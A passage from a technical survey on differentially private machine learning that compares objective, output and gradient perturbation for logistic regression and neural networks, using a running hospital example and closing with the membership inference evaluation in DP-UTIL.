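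A single record can also make ordinary SGD converge to a different minimum. The appendix of *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (2022) constructs a loss that is strongly convex on each of several pieces but not overall. If SGD uses one particular record even once, the weights almost surely converge to 1. Given enough steps, SGD will very probably use that record, so the stability bound stays above a constant however large n is.

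Shrinking the steps gives a small bound on average, but that average is not enough for a privacy proof. With step size a/(βt) at step t, Zhang and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds of order T^a/n^(1+a) for non-convex losses. For a = 0.5, 10,000 records and ten passes over the data, this is about 0.0003, leaving out constants. The bound averages over the random choice of records, and it is small mainly because a given record is unlikely to come up early, when the steps are large. A privacy proof can ignore only events rarer than δ, and the first step uses a given record with probability 1/10,000, which is ten times the hospital's δ. If the record does come first, the only useful limit is the distance that the two runs can travel, about 12 for L = β = 1.

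### Outputs that only one dataset can produce

The privacy proof for objective perturbation works backwards from the published weights to the random vector b, so every weight vector must be the minimum for exactly one b. The two-valley loss does not meet this requirement.

Suppose all n records have x = 1 and y = 0. Whatever the size of b, the global minimum of J(w) + bw lies above +1 if b is negative and below −1 if b is positive, so it never falls between the valleys.

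The edges of this gap depend on the data. Adding one record with x = 0 and y = 0, whose loss is w⁴/4, moves the valleys inwards to ±√(n/(n + 1)), which is ±0.99995 for 10,000 records. The method can then publish a weight of 0.99997, which was impossible without the extra record. No finite factor e^ε can bound a change from zero to a positive probability, so the method cannot satisfy ε-differential privacy with δ = 0.

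δ would have to cover all such outputs. With the extra record, the published weight lies between −1 and 1 exactly when b does. At σ = 20, the noise that the formula of Kifer and colleagues gives for the hospital, this happens with probability 0.04, which is 4,000 times the δ that the hospital wants. The probability doesn't depend on n, because the strip of new outputs gets narrower at the same rate as the noise moves the minimum less. Reducing it to 0.00001 would take σ ≈ 80,000. With 10,000 records, a single standard deviation of that noise moves the weight from 1 to about 2.2.

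A ridge penalty strong enough to remove the hump also removes the valleys. Without the penalty, the objective's second derivative at w = 0 is −n, so Λ has to be at least n = 10,000, not the hospital's 100. The objective without noise then has its only minimum at w = 0.

A trainer also cannot verify that a network has reached a global minimum. Approximate minima perturbation checks that the gradient is small, and strong convexity guarantees that the minimum is close. Without convexity, a small gradient does not guarantee this. In the two-valley example with S = 0, the gradient is zero at +1, at −1 and at the top of the hump. The newer versions of objective perturbation by Watkins and Arora and by Cortild and Cartis still assume convexity. Cortild and Cartis's version also requires each record to add curvature in only a few directions, but in a neural network a record can add curvature in very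 many directions.

### Objective perturbation without convexity

*Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization* (Neel, Roth and colleagues, 2019) gives two algorithms whose privacy proofs do not assume convexity. Both rely on an optimisation oracle, a solver that can find the global minimum of a perturbed objective.

#### Weights on a grid

The first algorithm restricts the weights to a discrete set, in which any two candidates are at least τ apart and none is longer than D. It gives each candidate w an extra coordinate, chosen so that every extended vector π(w) has length 1:

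π(w) = (w, √(D² − ‖w‖²)) / D

It then draws one Gaussian vector η and publishes the candidate that minimises the total loss minus η·π(w).

The extra coordinate lets the noise select any candidate under any dataset. Suppose the candidates are −1, 0 and +1, with D = 1. An ordinary linear term can never select 0 if 0 lies on the hump. After the extension, the candidates become (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a large enough noise value in the second coordinate selects 0.

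For the privacy proof, Neel and colleagues take a noise vector η that makes ŵ the winner and add c·π(ŵ) to it, for some number c. This gives ŵ an extra advantage over any rival v of at least (c/2)·‖ŵ − v‖²/D². If G is the most that one record's loss can change per unit of distance, replacing a record can help the rival by at most 2G‖ŵ − v‖. Since the rival is at least τ away, c = 4GD²/τ is enough to keep ŵ the winner on the neighbouring dataset. Gaussian noise with

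σ = 7GD²·√(ln(1/δ)) / (τε)

is meant to hide a shift of this size.

The last step has a gap because it bounds the noise in the direction π(ŵ) as if that direction were fixed in advance. But ŵ is selected partly because it points along the noise, so the noise in its direction tends to be large. Redberg and colleagues found that the 2012 proof for convex losses missed the same dependence. A safe argument has to allow for the full length of the noise vector, which grows with the square root of the number of weights.

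Neel and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Adult census data. Balancing the classes left 15,682 people, and they used 7 of the features, encoded as 23 numbers. The task was to find the linear classifier with integer weights that makes the fewest mistakes. The number of mistakes is not a convex function of the weights, so they wrote the search as an integer program. Gurobi, a commercial solver, solved every instance, often quickly but sometimes only after a long run.

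Averaged over 15 runs, the classifier was substantially more accurate than logistic regression trained with DP-SGD, even though Neel and colleagues had chosen the features to suit logistic regression. The proven accuracy is much weaker than the measured accuracy. At ε = 1, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is within 1.3 of the best possible, which is no guarantee because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The privacy is also weaker than stated. The experiments used δ = 1/n², about 4 × 10⁻⁹, but accounting for the full length of the noise raises δ to about 0.0001 at ε = 1.

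The public code trains linear classifiers, not networks, and Neel and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond 30 features. If the hospital used the formula for a network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units, and weights of −1, 0 or 1, the network would have 5,569 weights and σ would be about 260,000. No model can make more than 10,000 mistakes on the hospital's patients. Closing the gap in the proof would multiply the noise by about twelve. The integer program would also need a yes-or-no variable for every hidden unit and every patient, or about 1.3 million variables.

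This algorithm's guarantee depends on the solver finding the true minimum. An integer programming solver can certify that it has done so. The same group had earlier shown how to use such certificates to give a guarantee that holds even when the solver fails, but gradient descent on a neural network doesn't produce one.

#### Averaging many perturbed solutions

The second algorithm allows continuous weights and an approximate solver. It requires losses between 0 and 1 with bounded slope. It solves many copies of the problem, each with its own random linear term, then averages the solutions and adds Laplace noise to the average.

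Averaging perturbed solutions helps privacy, as the two-valley loss shows. One record can move a single perturbed solution from −1 to +1. But if the random term has a standard deviation of 20, a record with y = 1 changes the fraction of solutions that land near +1 by only about 0.02, which moves the average by about 0.04.

However, the average may be a useless model, because if the solutions split evenly between the valleys, their average lies on the hump. This is why the accuracy proof needs convexity but the privacy proof doesn't. In a network with hidden units, the split never goes away, because copies of the network with their hidden units reordered fit the data equally well and only the random term decides between them.

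The noise also grows quickly with the number of weights d. When each weight is confined to an interval of length 1, the proof bounds the expected movement of a solution by a term of order 250·G·d² divided by the average size of the random term. With G = 1 and 20 weights, limiting this movement to 0.01 requires a random term of average size 10 million on each weight. With a million weights, it requires 2.5 × 10^16. The total loss to which this term is added is at most n. The experiments and the public code cover only the grid version.

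### Noise on the coefficients of a network's loss

The functional mechanism perturbs a polynomial approximation of the loss. It doesn't need convexity or an exact minimum, so researchers have tried in several papers to extend it from logistic regression to neural networks.

*Preserving Differential Privacy in Convolutional Deep Belief Networks* (2017) applies it to a type of network that learns one layer at a time. Each hidden layer has an energy function, which training lowers on the observed data. The method replaces this function with a Chebyshev polynomial approximation and adds noise to the coefficients. It stacks the resulting private layers, then does the same to the loss of the final classification layer. *Adaptive Laplace Mechanism* (2017) trains a deep network with a total privacy budget of ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. It uses ε₃ to add Laplace noise to the coefficients of a Taylor approximation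 of the loss for each training batch, and the rest for the layers below.

In logistic regression, the trainer can release the coefficients once because they stay fixed. In a neural network, they change during training because the inputs to the last layer are the outputs of hidden units, which change whenever training updates the layers below. The trainer has to either release new coefficients after each update, using more of the privacy budget each time, or freeze the lower layers first.

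The trainer also can't go back to the raw records to improve the lower layers without a separate privacy mechanism. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) describes the same restriction for the functional mechanism in general. It says the minimisation must not use the original data and cites grid search as a way to do this. With ten values per weight, a grid for the hospital's 20 weights already has 10^20 points.

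Even a single release is noisy. For a last layer with 64 inputs between −1 and 1 and one yes-or-no output, the second-order approximation has 2,144 coefficients, and one patient can change them by up to 544 in total. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise on each coefficient has a standard deviation of about 1,500. By comparison, the coefficient for a pair of inputs, summed over 10,000 patients, is at most 2,500 in absolute value.

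The proofs in these papers cover particular constructions, and the accuracy depends on how well a low-order polynomial approximates the true loss. The papers do not provide a way to perturb the objective once for an existing network with its usual loss.

### Convex stand-ins for small networks

A different approach replaces the network's training problem with a convex one. In 2020, Pilanci and Ergen showed that this can be done exactly for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the two problems have the same minimum value, and the best network weights can be computed from the convex solution.

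The exact convex counterpart of the network doesn't suit the convex privacy proofs. It has a separate block of variables for every pattern of active and inactive records that a ReLU unit could produce on the dataset. For 10,000 patients and 20 features, the upper bound on the number of patterns is about 10^64. The patterns also depend on the records, so the optimization problems for two neighbouring datasets can have different variables. The penalty also resembles the lasso penalty, which isn't strongly convex.

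In *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy*, Romijnders and Koskela (2024) use a random sample of the patterns and add a ridge penalty to make the problem strongly convex. They train with noisy gradients on fixed, disjoint batches, rather than with objective or output perturbation, and apply a 2024 privacy analysis that covers only the final weights. On standard image classification tasks, their model was about as accurate as a two-layer ReLU network trained with DP-SGD at the same privacy level.

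Fixed batches make training simpler. With Poisson sampling, a computer that can hold 256 records per batch has to aim for an average of about 230, and about 4% of batches are still too large. The privacy benefit appears only with a strong ridge penalty or long training. In an example with 60,000 records and batches of 1,000, the product of the step size and the penalty λ had to be around 0.0001 to 0.0002 for the final-weights analysis to beat the standard one after 400 passes. The penalty affected accuracy only slightly at 0.0001 but lowered it considerably at 0.0002.

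The sampled problem could also make objective and output perturbation possible. If the trainer draws the patterns from random directions that don't depend on the data, each pattern switches a copy of the features on or off, and the model is linear in its weights. With logistic loss and clipped features, the problem becomes ordinary logistic regression on a longer feature list, so the convex proofs apply. The trainer then publishes a private version of this approximation, not of a given network. The method of Romijnders and Koskela does not extend directly to the deep networks in common use, although other researchers have found convex forms for some networks with more layers.

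### Training only the last layer

Objective and output perturbation do work for one common use of deep networks. A trainer can freeze a network pretrained on public data and use the outputs of its last hidden layer as features. Fitting a yes-or-no classifier to these features is logistic regression. The trainer clips each feature vector to length at most 1, adds a ridge penalty and uses either method with its privacy proof unchanged.

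The frozen network can be deep and non-convex because the private records never influence its weights. For the same reason, the last layer's guarantee covers the whole published model. If the private records helped train the frozen part, that guarantee would not cover what the frozen part reveals, and the trainer would need DP-SGD or another private method for it, which would increase the total ε.

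Suppose the hospital had 768 features from a frozen image network instead of its 20 measurements, with the same 10,000 patients and Λ = 100. Output perturbation would still need σ ≈ 0.097 on each weight by the classical formula, and would still shift a patient's score by about 0.097, because neither number depends on the number of features. Objective perturbation would still need σ ≈ 7.4. The average rise in the training objective does depend on the number of features, and for objective perturbation its bound grows from 5.5 to 210, or 0.02 per patient.

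The method depends on the quality of the frozen features. It can't adapt the lower layers to the private data, so it suits tasks that resemble the public ones. With more than two classes, a trainer who uses Gaussian objective perturbation has to divide the privacy budget among several yes-or-no classifiers.

### Noise on the softmax outputs

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, July 2026) reports much higher accuracy for whole networks. Its method adds randomness to the predictions used to compute the loss. A classifier's softmax layer turns its scores into a list of probabilities, p, one per class. For each record in a batch, the method draws a new list from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters rp + α, where r and α are fixed numbers. It computes the loss from the random list and the true label, then updates the weights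 by ordinary backpropagation.

The approach is attractive because one record's softmax output can change by only a limited amount, whatever the architecture or weights, so the trainer doesn't need to clip gradients. The change is limited because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The method is meant to protect only the inputs and treats the labels as public.

It reached 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4 with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.00001, compared with 92.35% without privacy. Rao and colleagues cite DP-SGD results of 56.4% and 73.5%, but DP-SGD also protects the labels. The code is public.

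The privacy proof doesn't hold, though, because it treats backpropagation as post-processing of the random probabilities, when backpropagation also uses the records. The gradient with respect to the weights depends on how each weight affects the scores, and the trainer needs the original input to compute that. In the last layer, for example, each record's gradient is a random number per class multiplied by the exact outputs of the hidden units.

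Softmax regression, the simplest model the theorem covers, shows the consequence. The gradient of a weight attached to feature k is proportional to the record's value of that feature. Suppose Anna is the only person in the data whose value isn't zero. The weights attached to feature k then keep their starting values throughout training unless a batch includes her record. In the CIFAR-10 settings, each record joins each of 20,000 batches with probability 0.005, so at least one batch is practically certain to include hers. Anyone who knows the starting weights, which the proof doesn't assume to be secret, can therefore tell whether her record was in the data. No useful ε and δ hold in this case, so the accuracy figures don't come with the stated privacy guarantee.

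Adding the noise to the gradients would fix this, but it would also bring back the clipping and the noise on every weight that the method was designed to avoid.

### Library support

The software libraries follow the same division. For their logistic regression experiments, Jarin and Eshete used the objective perturbation in IBM's Diffprivlib 0.4, which implements the algorithm of Chaudhuri and colleagues for logistic regression with a ridge penalty. They added the output noise themselves. They used TensorFlow Privacy for gradient perturbation, with both logistic regression and neural networks. Opacus, the PyTorch library that Rao and colleagues used for some of their DP-SGD baselines, also trains networks with clipped, noisy gradients.

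TensorFlow Privacy also has a function for objective perturbation, *tf_privacy.logistic_objective_perturbation*, which trains only logistic regression models and follows the 2012 algorithm of Kifer and colleagues. It trains for a chosen number of epochs, but the theorem covers only the exact minimum. It also accepts any number of classes, while the corrected proof covers only two. According to its documentation, it returns a list of test accuracies, one per epoch, so it is more suitable for experiments than for producing a model to publish.

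In recent tests of new noise distributions, Liu and colleagues likewise used output perturbation and approximate minima perturbation for convex losses, but gradient perturbation for deep networks.

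## Accuracy on logistic regression: output, objective and gradient perturbation compared

For logistic regression on trusted data, a trainer can publish a private model by output perturbation, objective perturbation or noisy gradient steps. The running example already suggests how they rank. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, with the tightest accounting for each method, the hospital's weights carry this much noise:

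| Method | Noise per weight, ridge curvature only | Noise per weight, with the data's curvature | Rise in total training loss, with the data's curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 11 |
| Objective perturbation | 0.074 | 0.033 | 2.4 |
| 100 full-batch noisy steps | 0.070 | 0.031 | 2.2 |

The last row applies when the step size suits the curvature and shrinks as 1/t. If the ridge penalty supplied all the curvature, the three methods would be nearly equally accurate. The patients' records also add curvature, but output perturbation can't use that extra curvature.

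Even a rise of 11 is only about 0.001 per patient over 10,000 patients. The ridge penalty can increase the loss far more, by up to 0.13 per patient at Λ = 100, so the weakest penalty each method can use matters more. Output perturbation does best near Λ = 30, where noise and penalty together increase the loss by up to about 0.05 per patient. Objective perturbation can use Λ = 2.5 with σ = 9.1, which lowers the same kind of estimate to about 0.004.

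### Worst-case rates

The theoretical bounds rank the methods differently. *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) collects the known bounds on the excess average training loss. The table lists them with the number of gradients each method computes. Here λ is the strong convexity of the averaged objective, the slope bound L is 1, and the table omits factors of log(1/δ).

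| Method | Convex loss | Strongly convex loss | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | (√(βd)/(nε))^(2/3) | βd/(λ²n²ε²) | Same as training without privacy |
| Objective perturbation | √d/(nε) | d/(λn²ε²) | About n·log n |
| DP-SGD | √d·log^(3/2)(n)/(nε) | d·log²(n)/(λn²ε²) | About n² |

In *Private Empirical Risk Minimization, Revisited*, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) proved lower bounds that match the last two rows of the table up to logarithmic factors. Yu and colleagues credit the objective perturbation row to Chaudhuri and colleagues, but the bound in that row requires Gaussian noise and a nonzero δ. Chaudhuri and colleagues originally used gamma noise with δ = 0, and their bound has d² where the table has d.

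For the hospital, the rates in the strongly convex column give 0.002 per patient for output perturbation, 0.00008 for objective perturbation and 0.007 for DP-SGD. The direct estimates above are 0.0011, 0.00024 and 0.00022, in the same order. DP-SGD ranks last by these rates only because of the log²(n) factor, which is 85 for 10,000 patients and comes from the proof technique.

The constants in a bound matter as much as the logarithms. Watkins and Arora give a bound with every constant written out, for gradient descent on a perturbed objective. Suppose the hospital wants a model that does nearly as well on new patients as the best weight vector of length at most 5. With 99% probability over the sample, the bound guarantees only that the model's expected loss is at most about 1.7 above that vector's. A model with all weights at zero has a loss of only 0.69, so the bound is not useful for 10,000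 patients, although it shrinks at the right rate as n grows.

For the hospital, n·log n is about 92,000 gradients, or nine passes over the data, while n² is 100 million, or 10,000 passes. The n² count comes from the proof that DP-SGD reaches the optimal worst-case rate. Nobody runs it for that long on such a problem, and the experiments below use 80 passes or fewer. The n·log n count depends on solving the perturbed problem accurately. Watkins and Arora note that the error bound of approximate minima perturbation has an extra term for the solver's tolerance, and that term becomes negligible only when the tolerance on the averaged gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

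### Objective against output perturbation

Chaudhuri and colleagues compared output and objective perturbation at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, with neighboring datasets differing by the replacement of one record. On the Adult census data, the error was 21.6% with objective perturbation, 24.0% with output perturbation and 15.3% without privacy. On the network connection data, the errors were 1.1%, 3.0% and 0.2%, respectively. A support vector machine with a smoothed hinge loss had errors in the same order on both datasets.

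Objective perturbation did better because it works with a weaker ridge penalty. On Adult, its error was lowest at λ = 10^(−2.5), where the penalty alone raises the error to 19.0% and the noise adds 2.7 points. Output perturbation had an error of 31.6% at that λ, so it needed the stronger penalty of λ = 0.01.

Objective perturbation also has a minimum ridge weight. If the trainer sets λ below about 0.00011, the algorithm replaces it with its own weight, equivalent to λ ≈ 0.0002. This is why the error was the same 82% at λ = 10^(−4), 10^(−7) and 10^(−10), far worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

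Their theory also favors objective perturbation. To get within a distance a of the expected loss of some reference weights w₀, output perturbation needs a number of records that can grow as d‖w₀‖²/(a^(3/2)ε), while the corresponding term for objective perturbation is d‖w₀‖/(aε). The ratio is ‖w₀‖/√a, so for weights of length 5 and a = 0.05, output perturbation would need about 22 times as many records, ignoring constants.

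They also tested both methods with private tuning of λ. On the network data, objective perturbation had the lower error at every setting tested, with ε at 0.01 and 0.05 and 60,000 to 120,000 training records for each of five values of λ. The error of the private methods usually fell as the data grew, while the error without privacy stayed flat.

### The disagreement over gradient perturbation

Iyengar and colleagues, who proposed approximate minima perturbation in 2019, found it more accurate than DP-SGD. Yu and colleagues reran the comparison later that year on the same benchmark datasets and found the opposite. They reused Iyengar and colleagues' code and settings for objective and output perturbation, and wrote their own noisy gradient methods. The table gives test accuracy at ε = 0.1, except for the ten-class MNIST digits, where ε = 1. Each figure averages 20 runs with δ = 1/n².

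| | Adult | MNIST | Real-sim | RCV1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 45,220 | 65,000 | 72,309 | 50,000 |
| Features | 104 | 784 | 20,958 | 47,236 |
| No privacy | 84.8% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Output perturbation | 77.4% | 69.4% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Approximate objective perturbation | 79.3% | 71.9% | 73.1% | 64.5% |
| DP-SGD | 80.4% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| Noisy full-batch steps | 80.9% | 88.6% | 76.1% | 74.9% |

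The gap is largest on MNIST because the output and objective methods trained ten yes-or-no classifiers, each with a tenth of the privacy budget, while the gradient methods trained one ten-class model with the whole budget. On Adult, which has two classes, full-batch gradient steps beat objective perturbation by 1.6 points.

Yu and colleagues give two reasons why their DP-SGD did better than the earlier version by Iyengar and colleagues. They calculated the privacy loss numerically instead of setting the noise from a general upper bound, so they could add less noise. They also halved the learning rate midway through training instead of keeping it constant. In the hospital example, shrinking the step size nearly halves the noise left in the weights, so both changes can easily move accuracy by a few points.

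Redberg and colleagues' tighter accounting for objective perturbation, which cuts the hospital's σ from 20 to 7.4, did not yet exist in 2019. The comparison that year therefore used modern accounting for the gradient method but loose accounting for the objective method.

#### An explanation from curvature

Yu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for their results. The standard bounds for strongly convex losses depend on the smallest curvature of the objective, which for logistic regression is often just the ridge weight. They replace it with an expected curvature ν, which they estimate as

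ν ≈ (s²·tr(H) + ∇F(w)·(w − w*)) / (d·s² + ‖w − w*‖²)

F is the averaged objective, H its matrix of second derivatives, w* its minimum and s the noise on each weight after a step. When the noise is large compared with the distance to the minimum, ν is close to tr(H)/d, the average curvature over all directions, which can be much larger than the smallest curvature. On four small linear regression datasets, the smallest curvature ranged from 0.000009 to 0.007, and the average from 0.19 to 0.40.

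Yu and colleagues argue that only gradient perturbation can benefit from this, since the other methods add no noise during training, but two things weaken their argument. First, their plots showing ν near the average curvature use s = 1, while their noise formula gives s of about 0.05 for Adult at ε = 0.1, with 200 steps and a step size of 1. At that level, the average curvature dominates ν only once the weights are within about 0.5 of the minimum. Second, objective perturbation also benefits from the data's curvature in practice, as the hospital's 0.033 against 0.074 shows, even though its worst-case bound does not account for it.

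Stopping early probably matters more. Taking T steps with learning rate η regularises roughly like a ridge penalty with λ = 1/(ηT). Yu and colleagues chose T from 50, 200 and 800, and η for full-batch steps on Adult from 0.1, 1 and 5. These nine combinations correspond to λ from 0.00025 to 0.2. Chaudhuri and colleagues saw errors on Adult change by many points within that range. The ε that Yu and colleagues report covers one training run, but not the search for the best of the nine combinations.

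Redberg and colleagues report that a later comparison by McKenna, Paskov and Talwar, the 2021 workshop talk *A Practitioners Guide to Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, also found that DP-SGD often gives better accuracy than objective perturbation.

### The price of tuning

Publishing the best of several private models uses more of the privacy budget than publishing the model from a single run. Suppose one person's record can change the probability of a bad run by a factor of e^ε. If the trainer always does ten runs and publishes the best, the published model is bad only when all ten runs are bad, and one record can change the probability of that by a factor of e^(10ε).

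The simplest remedy is to count all ten runs against the privacy budget, as if the trainer had published them. With Gaussian noise, every run then needs √10, or about 3.2, times as much noise. In 2022, Papernot and Steinke proposed a method that uses less of the budget. The trainer draws the number of runs at random, keeps it secret and publishes only the best run. A poor result then reveals less about any one person, since it may just mean that there were few runs.

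Redberg and colleagues used this method to test whether DP-SGD's lead survives when it has to pay for tuning. They compared three procedures:

- DP-SGD with free tuning tries ten learning rates between 10^(−8) and 0.1 and keeps the best, but its ε counts only one run. Its true guarantee is weaker than the stated one.
- DP-SGD with paid tuning covers the same range with a random number of learning rates, 15.4 on average and more than ten with 90% probability. Each run has extra noise, so the stated ε covers the whole search.
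- Objective perturbation, in its approximate form, tries ten learning rates between 0.08 and 0.5 on one perturbed objective, which uses no extra budget.

The free search in objective perturbation can even use the private records, as long as the trainer picks a solution before adding the final small noise.

DP-SGD ran for 60 passes with batches of 256 on average and the Adam optimiser. Objective perturbation used L-BFGS, a solver that estimates curvature and reaches a precise minimum quickly. All three used δ = 0.00001 and clipped gradients to length √2, which is the natural limit for a feature vector of length 1 with an added intercept. The accuracies are averages over ten trials:

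| Dataset | ε | DP-SGD, free tuning | Objective perturbation | DP-SGD, paid tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.61% | 81.37% | 78.32% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.54% | 83.18% | 82.40% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.19% | 83.99% | 83.66% |
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 93.85% | 90.05% | 77.34% |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 95.25% | 94.50% | 93.15% |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.43% | 95.30% | 95.17% |

Objective perturbation's accuracy always fell between DP-SGD's accuracy with and without counting the privacy loss from tuning. At ε = 0.1, counting this loss lowered DP-SGD's accuracy by 3.3 points on Adult and 16.5 points on Synthetic-L, an artificial dataset with few features. At ε = 8, it lowered accuracy by only 0.5 and 0.3 points. Redberg and colleagues report the same overall pattern on Synthetic-H and Gisette, which have many features.

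They point out two limits of their comparison. They used Rényi accounting for every method because the best known bounds for private tuning exist only in Rényi form, although numerical accountants give DP-SGD a tighter ε. They also tuned only the learning rate. Tuning the batch size and the number of passes as well might help DP-SGD when tuning doesn't count against the privacy budget, but would probably hurt it when it does.

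A further reason for caution is that DP-SGD needed a learning rate search across seven orders of magnitude, while the search for objective perturbation ran from 0.08 to 0.5. Someone who knows a sensible learning rate from public data or the mathematics of the problem needs a much shorter search or none.

The hospital could skip the search for a learning rate. The curvature of its summed objective is at most Λ + n/4 = 2,600 in any direction, so a step size of 1/2,600 is safe on every dataset. If the actual curvature is 225, then 100 full-batch steps of this size remove all but about 0.01% of the starting distance to the minimum. Each weight then carries noise of about 0.07, twice as much as with the well-chosen shrinking steps and about as much as with output perturbation. So for logistic regression, gradient perturbation often requires either a somewhat worse learning rate or a search that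 uses privacy budget, while objective perturbation avoids both.

Results on Adult can also be roughly compared across the papers. At ε = 0.1, objective perturbation reached 78.4% accuracy for Chaudhuri and colleagues, 79.3% for Yu and colleagues and 81.4% for Redberg and colleagues. Better accounting explains some of the rise, but the guarantees also got weaker, from δ = 0 to δ = 1/n² to δ = 0.00001, and the data preparation differed.

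### When features are as numerous as records

Adult has more than 400 records per feature, and MNIST has about 83. Genetic or image data may have as many features as records. Rates such as √d/(nε) are then uninformative, because d/n no longer shrinks as the dataset grows and accuracy depends on the unknown constants. Even without privacy, ordinary logistic regression with five or ten records per feature can be biased and more variable than textbook formulas predict.

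Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, calculate the exact error in this setting, constants included. They let n and d grow together with a fixed ratio r = d/n. The labels follow a logistic model with true weights w*, and the features are random and independent, scaled so that a feature vector has length about 1. For output perturbation with noise of standard deviation ν on each weight, the error is

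(1/d)·‖w − w*‖² ≈ (1 − a)²κ² + s² + ν²

κ² is the average square of the true weights. The trained weights behave like the true ones multiplied by a factor a, plus random scatter of size s. The first term is therefore the bias, the next is the scatter from the limited sample, and ν² is the price of privacy. The values of a and s come from three equations in three unknowns, which depend on the ridge weight Λ, the ratio r and κ. The third unknown, γ, measures how far the weights move in response to a small push on the objective.

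For objective perturbation, ν is the noise in the random linear term. The formula has no separate ν² at the end, because the noise enters through the equation for the scatter:

s² = γ²·(V/r + ν²)

V is the average squared slope of the loss at the fitted model. Noise added to the objective is multiplied by γ when it reaches the weights. When records far outnumber features, γ is close to 1/(Λ + cn/d), where c, the average curvature of the loss, is at most 1/4. For the hospital, this approximation gives 1/225, the same factor as in the earlier estimates.

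Objective perturbation loses its advantage when there are as many features as patients. With 20 features and 10,000 patients, the data add a curvature of up to 125 in each direction. With 10,000 features and 10,000 patients, they add at most 0.25 on average, so the ridge penalty supplies nearly all the curvature, and output and objective perturbation pass noise on to the coefficients at about the same rate. Objective perturbation still needs slightly more noise than a plain Gaussian release, so it can be less accurate.

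Dwork and colleagues plotted the two error curves against r at equal privacy. At many privacy levels the curves cross, so neither method is better for every ratio of features to records. They warn that the comparison depends heavily on the privacy bounds used, and the hospital example supports this.

They measure privacy by ρ, the bound on Rényi divergence from the section on output perturbation. For objective perturbation they prove

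ρ = ln(1 + β/Λ) + L²/(2ν²) + √(2/π)·L/ν

The last term comes from assuming that the noise always takes the worse sign, and it dominates at small ρ. Output perturbation at the hospital's noise of 0.070 has ρ ≈ 0.01, and this formula requires ν ≈ 105 to reach the same ρ with objective perturbation. The accounting of Redberg and colleagues, which works directly with ε and δ, requires only ν ≈ 7.4. With ν ≈ 105, objective perturbation would leave noise of about 0.47 on each of the hospital's weights, more than six times as much as output perturbation. With ν ≈ 7.4, it leaves less than half as much as output perturbation. Dwork and colleagues also prove tighter bounds in terms of ε and δ, which are better suited to a comparison at this privacy level.

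Yu and colleagues' experiments fit the idea that the ranking depends on r. Objective perturbation was more accurate than output perturbation on Adult and MNIST, which have few features relative to their number of records. The two were equally accurate on Real-sim, which has about 0.3 features per record. Output perturbation was 2.2 points more accurate on RCV1, which has nearly as many features as records. This evidence is only suggestive, because both methods used 2019 settings and the looser privacy accounting of that time.

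The same theory shows that objective perturbation can add a large error in linear regression with squared loss. If d is smaller than n and the ridge weight is close to zero, it adds r²/(1 − r)³ times ν² to the squared error. This factor is 0.014 for r = 0.1, 2 for r = 0.5 and 810 for r = 0.9. With more features than records, the error grows without limit as the ridge weight goes to zero, because the loss has no curvature in some directions to limit the noise.

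For DP-SGD, Dwork and colleagues have only a partial result. It covers a fixed number of steps, uses a system of equations that grows with the square of the number of steps, and has technical conditions that exclude the standard form of logistic regression. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, noisy gradient steps had the highest accuracy on RCV1, at 74.9% against 66.7% for output perturbation, but the privacy budget did not account for tuning.

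## All five methods measured together, with membership inference attacks

The comparisons above measured accuracy and took each method's stated ε as its level of privacy. In DP-UTIL, Jarin and Eshete also attacked their models, trying to tell from each model's outputs which records it had trained on. They added noise in all five places for logistic regression and in three for a small neural network. They found that prediction noise reduced accuracy the least on every dataset, that objective perturbation leaked least for logistic regression, and that gradient perturbation leaked least for networks. Much of this ranking comes from the settings they chose, and some of the results don't fit the noise they describe.

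### The DP-UTIL experiments

The experiments used one set of images and two tables of sensitive personal records. The accuracies below are for models without privacy.

| Dataset | Task | Training records | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ten kinds of object in small photographs | 15,000 | 37.5% | 39% |
| COVID-19 | Whether a patient is positive | 5,000 | 66.1% | 66.8% |
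| LendingClub | Loan grade, from A to G | 25,000 | – | 71% |

The figure of 5,000 for COVID-19 is the one they state, although the split they describe would give 10,000.

All logistic regression models used a ridge weight of λ = 0.0001 on the averaged objective. Input perturbation followed Fukuchi and colleagues, objective perturbation used the algorithm of Chaudhuri and colleagues, gradient perturbation used DP-SGD, and output perturbation added Gaussian noise to the finished weights. Prediction perturbation split the training records among 30 or 40 teachers and added Laplace noise to the vote counts, as in PATE. The neural network had two hidden layers of 64 units. Its input noise came from the formula of Kang and colleagues, whose privacy proof fails for networks. The stated ε ranged from 0.01 to 10,000.

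They measured accuracy by utility loss, the share of the non-private model's accuracy that the private model gives up:

utility loss = 1 − (private accuracy) / (non-private accuracy)

The comparison uses a membership inference attack that Shokri and colleagues published in 2017 to measure privacy. The attacker trains ten shadow models with the target's architecture on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can train a classifier to recognise members of a model's training set from its confidence scores. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target's outputs.

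Privacy leakage is the attack's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, meaning the share of members it flags minus the share of non-members it flags. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. Differential privacy caps the share of members flagged at e^ε times the share of non-members flagged, plus δ. The same cap applies to the shares of non-members and members that the attack clears. Adding the two inequalities gives

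leakage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

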